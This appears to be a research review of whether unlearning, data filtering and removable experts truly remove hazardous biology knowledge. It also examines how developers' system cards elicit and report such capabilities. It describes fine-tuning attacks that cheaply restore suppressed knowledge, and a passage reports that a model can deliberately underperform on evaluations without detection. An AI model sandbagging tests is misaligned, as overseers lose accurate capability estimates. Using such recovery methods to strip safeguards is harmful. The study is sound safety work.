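Representation Rerouting looks almost completely successful when tested only with prompts. The model scored close to chance on the target subject, the best prompt attack raised that score by only two points, and performance elsewhere fell very little. But changing the model itself brought its score on the target subject back to 66%, four points below the original.

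The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, yet they recovered more than 30 points against every method that had left the model usable. A single step recovered more than 25 points against six of the eight methods. Tamper Attack Resistance withstood the attacks best, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model often could not write fluently.

Most of the recovered score must have come from knowledge already in the model. The training examples came from biology papers, so they could have taught the model some answers, but 128 examples can't cover most of a test with more than 1,000 questions, and a single training step teaches even less.

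Some of the recovered accuracy may reflect test-taking skill rather than knowledge of biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so a model that has learned this habit but knows no biology could score well above the 25% expected from guessing. An unlearned model that scores 25% may have lost the ability to handle such questions, and a few steps of training could restore the habit along with the knowledge. But the habit alone can't explain scores of 57% to 71%.

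Che and colleagues also ran the attacks on nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other groups had fine-tuned, eight of them to refuse harmful requests. Attacks that changed the model defeated all of these safeguards too.

### What weight changes predict about prompts

A developer who never releases the weights may still want to know what fine-tuning can recover, because users might find prompts that recover the same knowledge. Che and colleagues found that three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in the attacks' success across the 65 models. Results from one attack therefore give some information about the others.

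For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much of the ability as the best of the five prompt attacks. AISI then contributed a prompt attack that the other researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

A few steps of fine-tuning therefore usually draw out at least as much of an ability as a new prompt could. They do not give an upper bound, since AISI's attack did better on five models. Even the original Llama model scored four points higher under the best prompt attack than under the best change to the model. The 65 models are also less varied than 65 independently trained models would be, because they all came from one starting model and most were successive versions from eight training runs.

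### Models that never saw the material

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and others on data filtered to exclude the hazardous subject. The models trained on filtered data can serve as controls for retraining tests. None of the models had instruction tuning, so the results apply directly to base models.

Their filter used a list of terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. The stricter version removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a final phase that used higher-quality data. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final phase and restored those it classified as harmless, so that phase lost only 5.0% of its documents. Filtering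 took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

To prevent guessing from the options, O'Brien and colleagues dropped items that other models could answer without seeing the question. They also scored the probability of each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. On this second test, the filtered models scored at chance. Representation Rerouting, which they call circuit breaking, lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did. But a lower score does not show that an unlearned model knows less than a filtered one, because the unlearned model had been trained on all the material.

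The difference between the unlearned and filtered models became much clearer when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned both on ordinary Wikipedia text. The unlearned models soon regained their biology knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. This is the clearest evidence that unlearning had only hidden the knowledge, since the Wikipedia text was not about biological threats and the models could have learned little about them from it.

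The researchers then trained the models on the hazardous biology documents themselves. The filtered models substantially resisted this training up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, the most the researchers tried. They were more than ten times as resistant as models treated with the unlearning methods in the comparison.

### How much that resistance is worth

Many training steps can still be cheap. The four fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run would cost about $50. They also interpret the *Deep Ignorance* result less favourably, taking the filtered model to recover at roughly 10,000 steps.

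Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has the right documents. O'Brien and colleagues argue that getting them is the harder part, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and texts with real hazardous detail could be even harder to obtain. Filtering may therefore do little to stop a biology expert with a good collection of papers but a lot to stop someone without one, and developers can't verify which kind of attacker they face.

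Filtering also did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and both the filtered and unfiltered models performed well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The filtered models could still read and apply facts they hadn't learned, so a filtered model with a search tool may be able to do what it can't do alone. Unlearning did interfere with this use of the prompt, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a helpful prompt together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can search for the information could also read it without the model.

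The unfiltered model in the experiment was also weak. The researchers trained it only until it scored about 50% on the ordinary WMDP-Bio test, barely above the 46% that comes from always picking the longest answer. A stronger model's general scientific knowledge might make up for more of the documents filtered out of its training data.

### Later studies of filtering

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, tested filtering on protein models, which learn to predict hidden parts of protein sequences. The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They pretrained some of them without viral proteins and then fine-tuned those models on the missing sequences. Fine-tuning restored the lost performance at every size. The most expensive recovery, for the largest model, cost between $47 and $79.

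Recovery became harder as model size increased, but even the filtered models had learned something about viruses. As models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models' predictions about mutations in viral proteins improved about 36% as much as the unfiltered models' predictions (confidence interval 13% to 60%), although the filtered models had seen no proteins labelled as viral. A model can evidently infer part of a subject from related data, so filtering the subject out of the training data does not ensure that the model learns nothing about it.

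In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject. They removed the most medical fifth of the pretraining data and measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers a filtered language model needed to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model. The largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed only about 100,000 tokens.

That is about 1/3,000 of the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because the studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, but it needs particular facts to answer questions about biology. The models were also smaller, and a small unfiltered model is easier to match. The number of tokens needed to regain an ability therefore means little without the test used to decide that the model had regained it.

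Applying unlearning (RMU) after filtered pretraining raised the requirement only to 0.15 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi also tried suppressing medicine during pretraining, by regularly adjusting the weights so that the model got worse at predicting some of the removed documents. That raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times what it was with filtering alone.

Neither model had been trained on the medical documents in the ordinary way, yet one was 20 times harder to teach. Slow recovery is therefore not a direct measure of how little a model knows, because it can mean that training has made the subject difficult to learn.

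Filtering seems to work less well on narrow harmful behaviours than on broad domains of knowledge, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of safe text and text rewritten for safety. Under ordinary sampling, the base model that had seen only safe text was the most likely to complete harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs specific documents to learn precise facts, but can be toxic or attempt to comply with a harmful request without them. So a developer who filtered out examples of bad behaviour can't assume the base model won't produce it.

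### Removable experts

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma et al., 2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge into parts of a model that the developer can remove. The method applies to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The researchers add new experts to a pretrained model, then train it so that hazardous text updates only the new experts, while the original experts train on general text without the new ones. The developer deletes the new experts before release, and can keep a complete version for trusted users.

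Qwen3.5-35B-A3B originally scored 83.2% on WMDP-Bio. The removal lowered its score to 32.4%, and ordinary post-training on 250 million tokens then raised it to 42.8%. With the best competing unlearning method, the same training raised the score from 44.1% to 78.3%. Always picking the longest answer gives 46%, so a model could score 42.8% through test-taking habits and little knowledge of biology, but it couldn't score 78.3% that way.

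The separation is incomplete, though, because some hazardous knowledge stays in the original experts and in the parts of the network that all tokens use. To remove what remains, Jin and colleagues apply a light round of RMU, the method used on Che and colleagues' models before they recovered from 26% to 57%. The 250 million tokens were also ordinary post-training data, so the result does not show how well the model would resist training on hazardous biology. The removal does not affect what the original Qwen model can do, because that model's weights are unchanged.

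### What internal measurements add

Retraining tests need suitable data and must be repeated for each training method. Looking inside the network could in principle show what it contains without retraining. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing capabilities, and that a little relevant training soon revives them. Arditi and colleagues (2024) later traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity. Both findings are consistent with how quickly refusals and unlearning can be reversed.

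Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, asked whether such traces differ between models that refuse equally well. At each of three sizes, they trained a pair of models from the same raw Qwen1.5 model. They gave one model safety training on 1,000 harmful requests. They first trained the other to comply with those requests, then gave it the same safety training. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, every version gave harmful answers less than 0.5% of the time on average.

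To read the models' internal activity, Yang and colleagues translated it into words at four points in each response. At each layer, they took the 20 words that the activity most favoured. Another language model, which didn't know which version the words came from, counted those that named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it. While refusing one request, for instance, a model's internal activity favoured the word "phishing". The researchers averaged the counts over 800 prompts and the middle and later layers. They also gave both models in each pair the same new harmful training:

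| Model size | Extra harmful words per list of 20, after earlier harmful training | Harmful answers after 200 new examples: safety training only | Harmful answers after 200 new examples: earlier harmful training | The same two rates after 1,000 new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.07 | 18.5% | 25.4% | 26.7% and 29.6% |
| 4 billion | 0.11 | 32.9% | 44.8% | 40.7% and 41.0% |
| 7 billion | 0.07 | 43.3% | 47.3% | 45.8% and 51.5% |

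The models with earlier harmful training relapsed faster at first, although their refusals had been no different from those of the other models. The gap was clearest in the 4-billion-parameter pair, where it was 12 points after 200 examples but had almost disappeared after 800. In the 7-billion-parameter pair, the gap was 4 points, which was smaller than the variation between the three training runs.

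The internal difference was small. Even in the 4-billion-parameter pair, it amounted to about one extra harmful word in every nine or ten lists. It also varied by subject, and in the largest models, the version with earlier harmful training had fewer harmful words than its partner on cyber abuse and on abuse aimed at people's identity. With a simpler translation method, the difference fell by more than half at 4 billion parameters and vanished at 0.5 billion.

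People checked a sample of the relevance judgements and agreed with those for 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms. This supports the claim that the words were relevant to the requests, but it doesn't show that the model had the skills to carry them out. A model has to recognise phishing to refuse to help with it, and it can represent the word without being able to write a convincing phishing message. The measurement would also miss an ability that does not show up as a single word, such as carrying out a long plan.

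The design also can't show whether knowledge was hidden or removed. Both models in each pair came from the same base model, so they had learned the same things in pretraining. The extra words could reflect what the harmful training taught, and both models may contain the rest of the hazardous knowledge equally.

Researchers have not established a count below which a model lacks an ability, and this is the main gap in any claim of absence. They could look for one by applying the same readout to models whose training data they know. O'Brien and colleagues published filtered, unfiltered and unlearned models partly for this kind of work, and noted in 2025 that little research had examined how deep and shallow ignorance differ inside a network.

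## What developers test and what they conclude

No internal measurement can yet show that a model lacks an ability, so developers decide how to release it based largely on how versions of it behave in tests. They publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. In the 2026 cards for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic and OpenAI describe tests of several post-trained versions of their models, but neither company lists the base model among the versions tested.

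### Which versions they test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists three kinds of snapshot (copies of the model saved during training): some that had gone through broad safety training, some that were helpful-only, and the final release candidate. Some snapshots did better on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) tests and others on cybersecurity, so Anthropic counted the highest score any snapshot reached. This makes an underestimate less likely than testing the release candidate alone, but it can't correct for a weakness that all the snapshots share, such as rarely showing an ability because of the post-training they have in common.

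Trials with human participants and red teaming take weeks, so Anthropic ran them on just one version, a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. It then compared the snapshot's scores on automated tests with the released model's and judged the two about equally capable.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights. Fable is for the general public and has more safeguards than Mythos, which is available to vetted customers. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards and reflecting the model's underlying capabilities. "No safeguards" can only mean none outside the weights, because Mythos still refused 90.3% of malicious coding requests in a test of 61 prompts, each run ten times. For the biology tests most prone to refusals, Anthropic took several scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot instead.

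Anthropic by default tested the final snapshot of Opus 5 with its safeguards, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). OpenAI also tested mainly the release version of Astra. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes helpful-only results for some of the most demanding biology tests, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested both a pre-release checkpoint and a helpful-only one.

Developers have practical reasons to concentrate on versions close to the product. One is relevance. Anthropic chooses between Mythos and Fable according to whether a test concerns the model's capabilities or what ordinary users will encounter. Another is cost. For models that don't advance the frontier, Anthropic may skip expensive work such as trials with participants, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. The companies also try to keep outsiders from getting the weights.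 Anthropic counts controls against weight theft among its protections, and OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints. Testing a base model is not an obvious priority in the weeks before a launch if outsiders can't run it and it does poorly on tests designed for assistants.

These are good reasons for a decision about one release, but they do not support a conclusion about the base model. The security argument also does not apply to developers that publish their weights. Even OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss started from a nearly finished post-trained model.

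### How they try to get the best performance

For the CBRN tests of Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave the model search and research tools, specialised software and agent scaffolds. The testers usually turned on extended thinking, which lets the model reason for longer before it answers. They studied failed attempts and rewrote the prompts to address the failures. Anthropic does not mention further training on hazardous tasks in its account of this work.

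Some tests allowed several attempts. Anthropic reported the best of five scores on two long virology tasks, and the share of puzzles solved within 30 attempts on Cybench, a set of security puzzles. That share was about 100%, so more attempts could have added little. But five attempts are too few to reliably detect a rare success. By the 95% standard, a model that fails all five could still have a success rate of up to 45%.

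The gain from better elicitation can vary greatly between tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, a prompt urging Opus 4.6 to use more tools and write its own tests raised its score from 80.8% to 81.4%. On a task that involved speeding up machine-learning code, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the performance Anthropic got with its standard scaffold. An evaluator who had seen only the SWE-bench result might have concluded that the model had little capability left to elicit.

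Astra's cybersecurity tests show how much conclusions can depend on the set-up. The security company Irregular tested the model in isolated environments without internet access. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one suite, including some that required finding unknown flaws in browsers and phones. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its defences in place, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category.

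OpenAI gave Astra a widely used browser and a hardened operating-system kernel, along with their source code, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that work on parts of a task). OpenAI's experts supervised but could not contribute ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some defences. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also broke into the kernel within 12 hours.

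The two groups used different targets and conditions, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. But Irregular's tests alone would have looked like evidence that Astra could not defeat a hardened system.

Results also depend on who is using the model. When three chemistry experts worked with Mythos 5.1 on weapons scenarios, two rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist. The third gave it a zero, meaning it provided no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search. Anthropic's science fellows tried a similar exercise in biology and found that they needed their subject knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers. A small panel's average rating may therefore be a poor measure of what the most skilled user could get from the model.

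Readers often can't judge how hard the testers tried to elicit a model's capabilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent model reports against STREAM, a reporting standard for such evaluations. The items poorly developed in all the reports included detailed lists of elicitation conditions and examples of the test material.

### Correcting scores for refusals

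Astra refused many of OpenAI's biology questions, so OpenAI published two scores for each of its four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. The ordinary score treats a refusal as a wrong answer, and the adjusted one treats it as a correct answer. SecureBio uses another method, which leaves refused questions out altogether. The fourth column below applies that method to OpenAI's figures:

| Test | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals counted as correct | Refusals left out | OpenAI's threshold |
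|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 60.2% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.4% | 45.4% | 43.1% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 86.4% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 63.5% | 57.0% | 36.4% |

How refusals are counted changes the result only on the tacit knowledge test, where Astra declined more than a quarter of the questions. Without an adjustment for refusals, Astra would have appeared to be well below the threshold.

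Leaving refusals out assumes that the model would have done equally well on the questions it declined, which may be wrong if those questions were harder than the rest. Counting every refusal as correct avoids this assumption, and OpenAI calls the result a conservative upper bound on performance. The bound applies only to what Astra would have scored had it answered every question with the same prompts and settings, so better elicitation could produce a higher score. The adjustment also depends on detecting every refusal. If post-training makes a model give a vague or incorrect answer instead of declining, the answer still counts as a failure.

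To look for less obvious signs of underperformance in the Opus 4.6 tests, Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts from four snapshots, one of them helpful-only. It had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade them for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness and signs that the model had considered such behaviour (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.6*). This method can catch a model that explains in writing why it is holding back, but it is much less likely to catch a sincere-looking answer that falls short of the model's best. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra can deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection when testers push it to do so.

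### What a helpful-only test leaves open

Testing a helpful-only model largely avoids the problem of refusals. If the model succeeds at a hazardous task, the evaluator knows that post-training this base model can produce the ability, however the public version behaves. If it fails, refusal is no longer the most likely reason, but other reasons are still possible.

Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, as its predecessor's helpful-only version had. The company believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

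A helpful-only version can also be worse than the released model in other ways. Experts who worked with the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 recorded scaling errors, figures that proved to be guesses, and overconfident plans. Anthropic cites these faults as part of its evidence that the model can't replace a leading specialist, but notes that some may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. If removing refusals made them worse, the red team tested a model that was weaker at science than the one Anthropic released. Taylor and colleagues similarly found that Llama models scored lower on most other evaluations after being trained to stop refusing.

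OpenAI gives results for both versions of Astra on three new tests, which it uses to judge whether the model could help an expert develop a new biological threat. All three are harmless proxies based on unpublished laboratory data:

| Task | Release version | Helpful-only version | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict how mutations change a human protein's function | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Rank how well bat coronaviruses enter different mammals' cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
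| Predict mutations in a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tasks and slightly worse on one. Refusals probably didn't keep Astra below the thresholds, since such tasks were unlikely to trigger them. It is uncertain whether Astra's failures on these proxies mean it would fail at the dangerous work itself. OpenAI set the thresholds, which it describes as preliminary, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

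A fourth test, which OpenAI is retiring, shows that a score of zero can be weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. The model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one did. Both versions of Astra scored 0.0%, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.6%. If a correct answer meant naming the one that binds, picking one protein at random would score about 20%. In that case, the zeros would reflect how Astra approached the question, perhaps by naming several proteins or none, more than what it knew about binding.

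Helpful-only models have usually been through the rest of post-training, including reinforcement learning. That training can narrow the range of problems a model solves in many attempts, as Yue and colleagues found in mathematics, and leaving out refusal training would not restore the lost range. Even with a helpful-only model, testers can miss a rare success if they take too few samples, and they cannot use scaffolds or training methods that have not been developed yet. OpenAI acknowledges this last point in its general description of the Astra tests, where it calls the results a lower bound and says that more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out behaviour that its testers did not see.

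### How they word their conclusions

Anthropic divided the hazard tests for Opus 4.6 into rule-out and rule-in evaluations. A rule-out evaluation is an easier task that a dangerous model should be able to do. If the model misses the target, Anthropic holds that it "can confidently determine" that the model does not yet have the capability of concern. If the model reaches the target, the test can no longer rule the capability out. A rule-in evaluation is a harder task meant to show that the model does have the capability.

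A rule-out evaluation is sound if the easier task really is necessary for the harder one and the model performed as well as it could. How confidently a developer can rule out a capability therefore depends on elicitation as much as on the score. Opus 4.6 passed most of Anthropic's automated rule-out tests for the CBRN-4 threshold, which concerns substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources, so those results could not rule out the capability. It was also the first Claude model to pass the lower threshold on all six tasks in one computational biology set.

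Anthropic then relied mainly on people. In one trial, biologists with PhDs had to work out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those who used Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic had originally treated fewer than 4.5 errors as an important warning sign, but lowered the threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts. The change did not affect the result, since the average was above both thresholds.

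The comparison with earlier models is less clear, because participants with Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than an earlier group with Opus 4.5 but had three days instead of four. A trial like this measures what one group achieved in a fixed time, but an attacker could spend months.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but admitted that the case for ruling it out was "less clear" than it would have liked. Other findings in the 2026 cards range from a firm positive to an open question:

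| Model and capability | Conclusion | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, CBRN-4 | Does not cross the threshold, with substantial uncertainty | Trials with participants and expert red teaming |
| Opus 5, new chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | Does not cross | Comparison with Mythos 5 |
| Mythos 5.1, known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Hard to say with full confidence, so treated as having the capability | More capable than earlier models treated the same way |
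| Mythos 5.1, new chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | Does not cross, with some uncertainty | Weaknesses in originality, judgement and accuracy |
| Mythos 5.1, autonomous influence campaigns | Inconclusive | Near-maximum score in a simulation |
| Astra, helping novices with known biological threats | Treated as having the capability, as a precaution | Three of four tests above the threshold |
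| Astra, helping experts with new biological threats | Need not be treated as having the capability | All four current tests below the threshold |
| Astra, Critical cyber level | Meets the threshold | Successful attacks on hardened software |

The only unqualified finding that a model has a capability comes from the cyber tests, where OpenAI could watch the model succeed. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the Critical level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI tightened security after deciding that Astra might reach this level, and later announced that it had.

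Since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic has acted on the mere possibility that a model has a hazardous capability. The company had not established that Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training to make CBRN weapons, but it applied the stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. This is a sensible way to use inconclusive tests, and it doesn't require the developer to prove that an ability is absent. If the model turns out to be harmless, the result is some unnecessary security and blocked requests, whereas leaving a dangerous model without the safeguards could be catastrophic.

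Anthropic used a weaker kind of argument for Opus 5. On automated tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. But Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in biology, so it concluded that Opus 5 did not cross CB-2 either. Such comparisons save a lot of work, but if the tests of Mythos 5 missed something, the conclusion about Opus 5 rests on the same mistake.

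Mythos 5.1 scored too high on the influence-campaign test for the result to be conclusive. Anthropic put the helpful-only version in a simulated social media environment and told it to run a campaign lasting several weeks. One scenario called for discouraging people from voting for a candidate, and the other for inflaming divisions within a country. The simulation added obstacles such as account bans. The model made eight attempts at each of three difficulty levels, and Anthropic reported the median score at the hardest level.

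Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 on a test that simulated a campaign, with Claude playing the targeted users. Those scores fall within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold, which requires a model to run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and to build relationships and change people's beliefs over time. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had reached the threshold, because the scores were too close to the maximum for the test to separate models near the threshold, and because simulated users may not respond as people do.

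Both objections are fair, but they apply to low scores too. Less than six weeks earlier, Opus 5 had scored 23.5 and 26.0 on the same test, and Anthropic had said the model was well below the capability needed for an autonomous operation. If tests with simulated users can't show that a model is persuasive enough to manipulate people, they can't rule that out either. The median is also a questionable basis for ruling out a capability, because an attacker could run the campaign eight times and keep the best result.

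The companies are deciding which safeguards a product needs, and their more careful statements fit that purpose. None of these conclusions is a claim that a base model lacks an ability. Readers go beyond the evidence when they treat "does not cross the threshold" as a permanent fact about everything that could be made from the same pretrained weights.

### What laws and company policies require

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation for models that pose systemic risks. Their methods should minimise the chance of underestimating the model's capabilities or being deceived by it, and should match what malicious users could realistically do. Anthropic lists the Code among the rules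 its compliance framework covers.

The comparison with realistic attackers resembles Clymer's substitution argument, in which a red team stands in for the attackers. By that standard, a developer that publishes its base weights would also have to test the model after further training.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a similar aim, which is to approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract from the model OpenAI plans to deploy. OpenAI tests with the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available at the time, and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses for safety reasons, which may have to be a separate helpful-only model. This goes well beyond testing the public product, but it concerns the deployment candidate and leaves out scaffolds developed later.

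The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied in 2025 dealt more directly with improvements made after testing. Anthropic had to assume that outsiders might jailbreak the model or steal its weights, so it tested versions without harmlessness training. It also had to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. Finally, it had to forecast informally how much further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next full round of tests. Such forecasts address the main weakness of a negative result, which is that later improvements could overturn it, but outsiders can check little of an informal forecast.

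Under version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic regularly tests its models against the risk thresholds and publishes a system card with each release. It also expects to publish a broader risk report every three to six months, covering its safeguards as well as its models. This schedule gives Anthropic regular opportunities to revisit old conclusions as elicitation improves, but does not by itself require anyone to retest an old base model.

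Bowen and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers report test results from both before and after they apply safety mitigations. Either result can mislead on its own, because a test of the protected model may show only that it refuses, and a test of the unprotected model does not show how well the safeguards work. In the disclosures the team reviewed, companies rarely evaluated both versions, and the results were often too vague to guide policy. The team recommended requiring developers to give both sets of results to approved government bodies.

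The 2026 cards partly follow this proposal. OpenAI gives paired scores for Astra that can be compared directly on three biology tests. Anthropic reports that the helpful-only version of Opus 5 was not capable enough to run an autonomous influence campaign and that the fully trained version refused to try, which separates a limit on ability from a safeguard. But a helpful-only model counts as a pre-mitigation version, so a developer could follow the proposal in full without testing the base model. To cover the base model too, a report would need a third set of results, either from the pretrained weights themselves or from new training that started from them.
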